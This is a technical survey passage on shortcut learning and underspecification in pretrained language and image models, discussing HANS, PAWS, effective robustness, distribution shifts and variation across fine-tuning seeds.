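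Results for the different parts of HANS fit this account. About 85% of the 727 pairs belong to the "lexical overlap" type, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT-base scored 75.8% on that type. It scored only 52.7% on the "subsequence" type, where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 59.1% on the "constituent" type, where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

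Performance on PAWS probably suffered because QQP has only 247 minority examples. The pattern in those examples is also harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each stress test, all of them soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complicated syntax.

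Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. This gain also depended on minority examples. Removing 228 of them from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

Rare examples also take longer to learn. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, because accuracy on MNLI levels off at about the third. Accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that used ordinary fine-tuning measured 53.8% for BERT-base on HANS, and Tu and colleagues got 62.5%, largely by training longer. Stopping when in-distribution accuracy levels off therefore tends to produce a model that relies more on the shortcut.

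These results don't fit well with the rule of thumb from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with a dataset's biases. Pretraining helped on HANS when the training data included the minority examples, which made HANS close to an in-support shift. It stopped helping once those examples were deleted and HANS became unfamiliar input. The earlier benefit probably came from better features, which the Cohen-Wang theorem leaves out. BERT already has features for sentence structure that a network trained only on MNLI may never learn, so a few hundred examples can be enough to connect them to the label. Without those examples, BERT's pretrained weights apparently didn't favour the right rule.

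The ability to learn from rare examples could be a disadvantage when those examples are wrong. This might explain part of what Mishra and colleagues saw with flipped labels, though neither paper tested the connection.

### Larger models and better data

The scores above are now out of date, as are the first attempts to repeat the tests at larger scale. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as BERT-base. Among the models with at least 85% ID accuracy, the best score was 98.9% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, 70.3% on the subsequence part, 71.2% on the constituent part, and 50.9% on PAWS. So scaling up nearly solved the part of HANS for which MNLI has the most minority examples. Changing the task data helped with the other parts. An 11-billion-parameter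 model trained on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, reached only 78.3% on WANLI's test set, but its accuracy held up on every part of HANS.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted chat models without fine-tuning them. On pairs where the right answer was "not entailed", GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap and 73.5% for subsequences. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 6.0% on those subsequence pairs and 99.7% on the ones where entailment was correct, as the shortcut predicts. The model had not been fine-tuned on MNLI for the test, so this bias came from pretraining or from the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A little task data could make the bias worse, as when three random MNLI examples in the prompt lowered the largest Llama 2's score on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 40.7% to 3.6%.

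*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three families of open models on 128 examples at a time. If MNLI's minority examples are as rare as Tu and colleagues counted, a random sample of 128 contains about 0.25 of them on average, so most samples contain none. The study is therefore an unintended repeat of the deletion experiment with stronger models. Guessing would score 50% on both HANS and PAWS. After training on MNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT (from 2022) scored 59.3% on HANS and 48.6% on PAWS. OLMo2, with 32 billion parameters, scored 61.5% and 66.9%, and SmolLM, a 2025 model with only 3 billion, scored 63.4% and 68.7%. Newer pretraining seems to produce some preference for the intended rule, particularly on PAWS, but SmolLM's HANS score is far below its 93.7% on MNLI. Some models' pretraining data may also have included the test sets,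 and checks for this were mostly inconclusive.

The main purpose of the study was to find out whether success on one OOD test predicts success on another. At each checkpoint $t$ of a fine-tuning run, Boglioni and colleagues measured ID accuracy $s_t^{\text{ID}}$ and accuracy $s_t^{d}$ on each OOD test $d$. They fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts the second from the first, and correlated what was left over:

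$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f_d\big(s_t^{\text{ID}}\big), \qquad \rho_{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2}\big)$$

A positive $\rho$ means that when a model does better on one test than its ID accuracy would suggest, it tends to do better on the other as well. For HANS and PAWS, after training on MNLI, $\rho$ was 0.84 for SmolLM and −0.49 for the largest OLMo2. The sign of $\rho$ also differed between models for other pairs of tests. A single stress test is therefore poor evidence that pretraining has resolved underspecification, because a model can move towards the intended rule on one test while moving away from it on another.

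Pretraining can also affect which shortcuts a model learns from the same task data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI. They had a language model propose surface patterns that might predict the label, then edited sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the prediction shifted. BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with contradiction that BERT exploited. The two models have nearly the same architecture and saw the same MNLI labels, so the difference probably comes from pretraining, although random seeds could account for some of it.

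### Spurious patterns in post-training

Developers now fine-tune chat models on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better, a stage called post-training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious patterns in either 10% or 90% of this kind of training data. They compared three methods on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers, DPO trains it to favour the better answer of a pair, and KTO trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

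| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: good solutions contain a certain word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: the chosen reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

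Most of the changes in accuracy are small, and some are increases. I would not take the rows where accuracy barely changes as proof of robustness.

A model can put a favoured word into every solution and still get the sum right, so you can't tell from accuracy alone whether it learned the pattern. But in the last row, a model that follows the pattern can't also answer the question. Accuracy collapsed after SFT, most of all for the 70-billion-parameter model, which fell from 47.2% to 7.0%. A tenth of the training examples still showed real answers, a much larger minority than MNLI's 0.2%. But this is closer to misspecification than underspecification, since the data mostly rewarded "no answer".

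Two other experiments come closer to the deletion test. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on reviews in which every mention of ambiance came with a high rating. The model lost accuracy when the test data reversed the pattern. Instructing it during training to rely on the pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the wording of the prompt influenced which rule it kept. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 4,038 restaurant reviews with every counterexample filtered out, so sentiment and ambiance were equally good predictors. The model trained on these reviews predicted a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned.

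### Recent models without fine-tuning

Comparisons with models trained from scratch are hard to extend to today's chatbots, because a network without pretraining couldn't process the questions. Researchers can still look for the old word-overlap shortcut inside pretrained models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. They checked whether the models' internal representations placed the original closer to its paraphrase than to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, word overlap caused errors at every depth of the network. Versions with and without instruction training behaved alike up to about the middle layers, so Rizwan and colleagues attribute the problem largely to pretraining.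 Models trained to measure similarity of meaning did much better when the distractor changed a name, but still struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation. However, a distorted representation need not produce a wrong answer, because later processing may correct for it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested answers directly, on models from early 2026 and before. Their starting point was a question that had spread on social media: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have understood this, or may just favour driving as the safe option. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right choice, as when the thing to be moved changes from a couch to a lamp. They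 scored each model by

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often it chooses the constrained option when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it does so when the constraint is gone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect $p_A$ of 1.00 but a $p_R$ of 0.18, so $S$ was about 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, did better. All ten models erred more often by applying a constraint that wasn't there than by missing one that was. Scored only on the scenarios where the constraint applies, as most earlier tests of this kind were, Opus 4.6 would have looked flawless.

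## Comparisons with image models trained from scratch

The HANS experiments could not rule out that pretraining had helped only by making the language models more accurate in general. This is easier to check for images, because hundreds of image models have been trained from scratch, and their results show the usual OOD accuracy for a given ID accuracy.

### The linear trend and effective robustness

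*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers. On many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line when OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a later test set built by copying the original collection procedure, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy across 219 models. On shifts like this, making a network larger, training it for longer or giving it more ID data moved it along the same line.

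The points form a straight line only on rescaled axes. The usual rescaling is the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed judging a model by its height above the line, which they named effective robustness. In the version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ come from models trained from scratch, and the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

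$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\big)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -0.4$, an ID accuracy of 80% on the line corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 67%, and 90% corresponds to about 81%. The table applies this line to three models. The accuracies of models A and B come from an example by Taori and colleagues.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Effective robustness |
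|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 67.1% | +7.9 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.1% | −5.1 points |
| C | 90% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0 |

Model B has higher OOD accuracy than model A but is less robust, because B does worse on OOD data than a typical model with the same ID accuracy. For example, a pretrained model C might have 90% ID accuracy and score 14 points higher on OOD data than a typical from-scratch model with 80% ID accuracy. If a typical from-scratch model with 90% ID accuracy also scores 14 points higher, then pretraining has improved C's accuracy on both ID and OOD data without making it more robust.

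A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained to withstand tiny image changes chosen to fool them. On video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without this training.

### Why there is a line, and when there isn't

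Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which the line appears. Each input $x$ has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with unit-length weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. Now suppose that the shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Putting the new values into the same formula gives

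$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta$$

If training provides no information about $\Delta$, then $\theta^\top\Delta$ is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. When $d$ is large, it is close to zero and all classifiers fall on one line. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data might contain information about $\Delta$. The last term could then be large and positive, which would put a pretrained model above the line.

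When the line is tight, from-scratch models with the same ID accuracy also have nearly the same average OOD accuracy, so in that respect there is little underspecification to resolve. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, showed no such line. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation. Effective robustness is therefore hard to use where underspecification is most obvious. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied only shifts with a strong linear trend, so their results don't cover cases like Camelyon17.

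### Pretrained models on natural shifts

Most of the methods that Taori and colleagues tested on 204 ImageNet models gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this didn't help reliably. Among the more accurate models, one trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line. Of two trained with Google's collection of 300 million images, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.23 points below it.

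The benefit also depended on the task. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) or FMoW (satellite images), the models were more accurate but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam (animal photographs from automatic cameras), the models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

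Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. On ImageNet Sketch, a test set of drawings, some pretrained models scored well above the trend line for models trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, none scored more than 1.80 points above it.

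*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines a problem with comparing models trained on different data. The study fitted one line to 36 models trained on ImageNet and another to 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. The usual measure relies on a single ID test set, but ImageNet is not really ID for a model trained on Flickr photographs, so that model's height above the ImageNet line may partly reflect the mismatch. All 55 pretrained models in the Cohen-Wang comparison were fine-tuned on ImageNet, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

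### Constructed shifts

To find out why the benefit varied, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways, producing two in-support shifts and two out-of-support shifts.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | all have a random tint | in-support | close to zero |
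| Label frequency | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | the frequencies are reversed | in-support | close to zero |
| Unseen tint | no added tint | all have a random tint | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

The from-scratch baseline was a single vision transformer, measured at different points in its training. The two pretrained models, CLIP and AugReg, had the same architecture. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, while AugReg learned from labelled images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both in several ways, including training a new final layer before the rest of the network, and found the same pattern with every method.

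We would expect this pattern from Theorem 4.1, although the theorem covers only linear models. The pattern also fits the idea that pretraining moves underspecification to an earlier stage. Tinted and upside-down pictures were new to the ImageNet task, but CLIP may well have seen similar ones in its web training data. Its apparent extrapolation from ImageNet may therefore be familiarity with such pictures from pretraining.

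The result for the spurious tint mostly held when Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied how strongly tint correlated with class. But when 90% of training images had the tint of their class and the other 10% had a random tint, pretrained models showed higher effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that random tints were then rare enough that the shift was almost out-of-support, so pretraining could help the model learn from the few randomly tinted images.

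### Sorting natural images

Natural shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated them by training a classifier to judge whether an image $x$ came from ImageNet (the reference dataset) or from the shifted dataset. Bayes' rule turns its answer into a ratio of probability densities:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{ref}\mid x)}{P(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{ref})}$$

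Images with a ratio of at least 0.2 went into the in-support part and the rest into the out-of-support part. If the two datasets were the same size, an image would count as in-support when the classifier gave it at least a one-in-six chance of coming from ImageNet.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Where pretrained models were clearly above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | neither part |
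| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 | out-of-support part |

The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore reweighted them to match the in-support images in difficulty, measured by how many from-scratch models got each image wrong. The advantage on the out-of-support parts of Sketch and ImageNet-R shrank but remained substantial.

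The in-support part of Sketch is weak evidence by itself because it has only 162 images. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is therefore about four points, and testing 55 models on the same images does not reduce it much. ImageNet-V2 has a much larger in-support part, but pretraining shows little benefit on its out-of-support part either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2's images look so much like ImageNet's that poor extrapolation isn't the problem, and that accuracy drops because more of them are hard. Pretraining therefore may not help even on images that this test classifies as out-of-support.

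### A small dataset without the bias

Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with dataset bias. If the rule is right, developers could rely on pretraining for variety and focus on building a small, unbiased task dataset.

They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. They measured robustness by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of gender and hair colour the model handles worst. A CLIP model fine-tuned on CelebA was barely above the line for models trained from scratch.

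Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took photographs of women and used an image editor to change the hair from blond to brown or black, or the other way round. They kept only the changes to the hair, because the editor sometimes also altered eye colour or skin tone. They included both the original and the edited copy in the new dataset, so hair colour was the only consistent difference between the two classes. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on just 64 of these images gave high accuracy and much better robustness than fine-tuning on all of CelebA.

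Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust relative to their accuracy, but they were much less accurate than the pretrained model, even with many more examples. The edited images included no men, and the pretrained model was more accurate on men than from-scratch models that matched its accuracy on women. In this experiment, removing the bias from the data corrected the reliance on gender, and with pretraining, 64 images of women were enough.

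The two remedies also worked together on FMoW, which tests models on later years than those in their training data and on regions with few images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from a CLIP model and then retrained its final layer with extra weight on the under-represented regions. The combination gave more effective robustness than either step alone, and the two steps mostly corrected errors on different images. CLIP alone gave some effective robustness here, whereas the ImageNet models of Miller and colleagues had shown none. The difference may come from the pretraining data, but the two studies also fine-tuned differently.

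### The conflict with HANS

The rule of thumb doesn't fit easily with the results of Tu and colleagues, since pretraining helped on HANS even though MNLI contains minority examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. The conflict might come only from a difference in metrics. Effective robustness subtracts the gain that comes with higher ID accuracy, while Tu and colleagues reported plain accuracy, and pretraining had also made BERT more accurate on MNLI. Checking this would require a line relating MNLI accuracy to HANS accuracy for models without BERT's pretraining, and only two points are available, the from-scratch BERT and the older network ESIM. ESIM scored ten points higher than the from-scratch BERT on MNLI and slightly lower on HANS. Pretrained BERT-base scored 84.5% on MNLI, and a line through the two points would put a model with that accuracy at about 48% on HANS. BERT-base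 scored 62.5%, so its effective robustness would be about 14 points.

But a trend that is flat at chance level can turn upwards. Taori and colleagues saw this on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply among more accurate models. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have made the stronger ones look remarkably robust. If someone could train a model from scratch to 84.5% on MNLI, it might also score well above 48% on HANS.

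The length of training provides stronger evidence against the measurement explanation. BERT's accuracy on HANS (OOD) kept rising long after its accuracy on MNLI (ID) had levelled off, so ID accuracy can't explain the whole gain. In the image experiments of Miller and colleagues, by contrast, longer training moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy.

A better explanation is that the theorem and the HANS experiment deal with different problems. Theorem 4.1 describes the weights that minimise the loss on a given set of examples, and those weights may still be poor if the relevant examples are rare. Whether a shift is in-support depends on what the training distribution could produce, but the theorem depends on what the actual sample contains. MNLI has 727 pairs of the kind that matters most for HANS. In a linear model, these pairs could add at most 727 directions to those that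 the other training examples determine, and the weights would keep their pretrained values in every remaining direction. Pretraining can therefore still affect the final weights when the data contains counterexamples. As the theory section showed, it can also supply better features, so that the model learns more from each rare example.

The exception in the tint experiment supports this explanation, since pretraining began to help there when counterexamples became scarce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret the HANS result in the same way. They expect the benefit to be limited, because pretraining helps the model learn from counterexamples but does not remove the bias.

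Scarcity can't be the only condition, however, because blond men are rare in CelebA and pretraining hardly helped there. Pretraining may help more when the intended feature is hard to learn. Networks trained from scratch could learn hair colour, as their robustness on the edited photographs shows, so pretraining had less to add. BERT trained from scratch scored at chance on HANS and had apparently not learned the sentence structure it needed. For pretraining to help, the training data must also contain some counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues deleted them, most of the pretrained models lost their advantage, even though the deletion made HANS more clearly out-of-support, where, by the rule of thumb, pretraining can help.

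The rule of thumb therefore needs a qualification. Pretraining can reduce reliance on a shortcut if the task data contain a few counterexamples and the model could not have learned the intended feature from those data alone. The best test would be a single experiment that varied the share of counterexamples from zero to one half, with and without pretraining.

### What average accuracy can hide

Effective robustness also depends on accuracy averaged over whole test sets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of OOD examples on which the linear trend fails. They found groups in which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and some of these made up more than half of the test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning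 metrics*, an MIT LIDS article about this research, gives the example of chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall but worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that a benchmark with a positive linear trend is usually a poor test of reliance on spurious correlations. If the shift made the shortcut harmful, models that used it to gain ID accuracy would lose OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), ID and OOD accuracy became negatively correlated on coloured handwritten digits when enough training labels were wrong. The same happened on a version of FMoW with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the model had fitted the noise.

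This criticism limits what we can conclude about natural shifts from a strong linear trend. It applies less to the spurious-tint experiment, where the correlation was known and the test removed it. But half of the training images in that experiment had random tints, so recognizing the objects also helped a model fit the training data. The strong trend found under this mild bias may not hold for data in which nearly every example supports the shortcut.

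### Choosing among pretrained models

Developers usually choose among pretrained models, rather than between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection*, measured how much that choice matters. They fine-tuned 100 models, ranging from 3 million to 600 million parameters, using over 120,000 GPU hours. In most of the tests, the training and test images differed in visual style. On PACS, for instance, the models trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches, and the test images were art.

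The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent. The ResNet-50 results come from an earlier benchmark study, which also included training algorithms designed for OOD data.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best special algorithm | Larger model with more pretraining data, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
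| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

Choosing a better pretrained model helped far more than any special algorithm. The better model made about 70% fewer errors than the best algorithm on PACS, but only 21% fewer on VLCS. Unlike the other datasets, VLCS contains only ordinary photographs, taken from four collections. The contrast between Sketch and ImageNet-V2 is similar, although the study did not set out to compare types of shift.

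The models in the last column are vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so they differ from ResNet-50 in architecture and size as well as in data. Across the whole collection, Naganuma and colleagues found that OOD error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Among models with the same architecture, more pretraining data also helped. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the quantity of pretraining data was the main influence on effective robustness after fine-tuning, while the variety of images and the choice of labels mattered much less. If pretraining works by passing on preferences from its data, we might expect the content of that data to matter more.

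Models with higher pretraining accuracy did not always do better on new tasks. EfficientNets, which were designed by an automated search for high validation accuracy, did worse on these tasks than expected from their ImageNet scores. Some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning. These weaknesses did not appear on the standard OOD tests for ImageNet, so a model that is robust on its pretraining task may not be robust after fine-tuning on another.

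Naganuma and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped each model's $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0.2. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, larger models and models pretrained on more data had lower calibration error, so they were less overconfident. Good calibration is useful when a task is underspecified, because users can take low confidence as a sign that the model may be wrong. But a model can be well calibrated on average while relying on a shortcut, if its confidence matches how often the shortcut works.

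The study reports OOD accuracy rather than effective robustness, and every model in it was pretrained. ID and OOD accuracy were highly correlated among the more accurate models. Much of the gain may therefore be an improvement along the line, like model C's in the example, which a better model trained from scratch would also have shown. Naganuma and colleagues left CLIP out of the main comparison to reduce the risk that pretraining had included the test images, because web images like those CLIP learned from include sketches similar to DomainNet's.

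## Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds

A better pretrained model raises average OOD accuracy, but developers who all start from the same one may still end up with models that behave differently. To measure these differences, researchers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times on the same data and change only the seed, which usually controls the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. They then compare how much scores vary on a stress test with how much they vary on ordinary test data.

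### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The copies performed similarly on MNLI, with accuracies from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the test pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labeled correctly by all 100 copies and 526 were labeled incorrectly by all 100.

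On HANS, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% when the hypothesis merely swapped the subject and object of the premise. The table gives results, in per cent, for six types of pair in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Type of pair | Illustration | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | "The lawyer thanked the judge" / "The judge thanked the lawyer" | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
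| Noun taken from a phrase | "The guard beside the singer saw the nurses" / "The nurses saw the singer" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Clause after "unless" or a similar word | "Unless the nurse slept, the guard left" / "The nurse slept" | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |
| Phrase inside the subject | "The singer beside the guard slept" / "The guard slept" | 0 | 35 | 12 | 7 |
| Passive | "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" / "The judge thanked the lawyer" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
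| Clauses joined by "or" | "The nurse slept, or the guard left" / "The guard left" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The copies agreed with each other on the last two types and were nearly always wrong. A researcher who tested only passives would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

For whole categories, the standard deviation was 12 points for lexical overlap, 4 for constituents and 2 for subsequences. Lexical overlap is also the category for which Tu and colleagues found most of MNLI's minority examples. So the copies may vary most where the task data contain a little evidence against the shortcut, although passives don't fit this explanation.

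Differences in how readily the copies answer "entailment" can't fully explain their different scores on these pairs, although a copy could score higher by giving that answer less often, without understanding the sentences any better. On the lexical-overlap pairs where "entailment" is correct, every copy scored between 93% and 98%. The copy that did best on the other half, with 55%, therefore averaged at least 74% over both halves, while the one that did worst, with 5%, averaged at most 51.5%. This means the best copy could often distinguish the two kinds of pair, which the worst could hardly do.

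McCoy and colleagues think that the loss surface has many equally good low points, so small random differences in training determine which one the model reaches. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more grammatical constructions. Pretraining was supposed to provide a strong enough inductive bias, but it did not do so here.

### Failed runs are a different problem

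Fine-tuned copies can also differ because some runs went badly. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After subtracting the noise from a finite test set, Jordan estimated true standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points. By these estimates, the true variance of BERT-large was about 100 times that of BERT-base.

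BERT-large's accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, so the worst runs had failed to learn the task well. Underspecification concerns models with nearly equal held-out accuracy, so most of this variation doesn't count as underspecification. A developer can spot the failed runs with an ordinary validation set and discard them. Jordan also cites remedies from earlier work, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate.

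For BERT-base, choosing runs by validation score was almost useless, because the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Their apparent advantage was luck with particular examples. Such luck also explains much of the small spread on MNLI among McCoy's copies, but their spread on HANS is far too wide for that. With about 1,000 pairs of each type, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on swapped subjects and objects, and the observed figure was 17.

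### Basins in the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of the variation in the weights of McCoy's copies. They took pairs of copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, mixed the weights in different proportions, and measured the loss $L$ of each mixture on held-out MNLI pairs. The height of the barrier between two copies is

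$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

If both copies have a loss of 0.4 and a mixture of them has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.2. When there is almost no barrier, researchers call the copies linearly connected and consider them part of the same basin of the loss surface. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by a stricter measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them.

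The fine-tuned copies fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. On the lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30.1% accuracy and the smaller one 9.6%. Copies in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Copies in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, but they tended to predict that a sentence entails any complete clause inside it, which is another shortcut. Pretraining had apparently narrowed the options to a few broad strategies, and neither of these two was the intended rule.

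The two groups' sizes, means and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical-overlap scores. Most of the rest is within the larger group, whose standard deviation was 11 points. The larger group averaged 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller group 83.9%, and no copy in the smaller group scored above about 84.2%. A developer who kept only the top scorers on MNLI would have avoided the bag-of-words copies but not the wide spread among the others.

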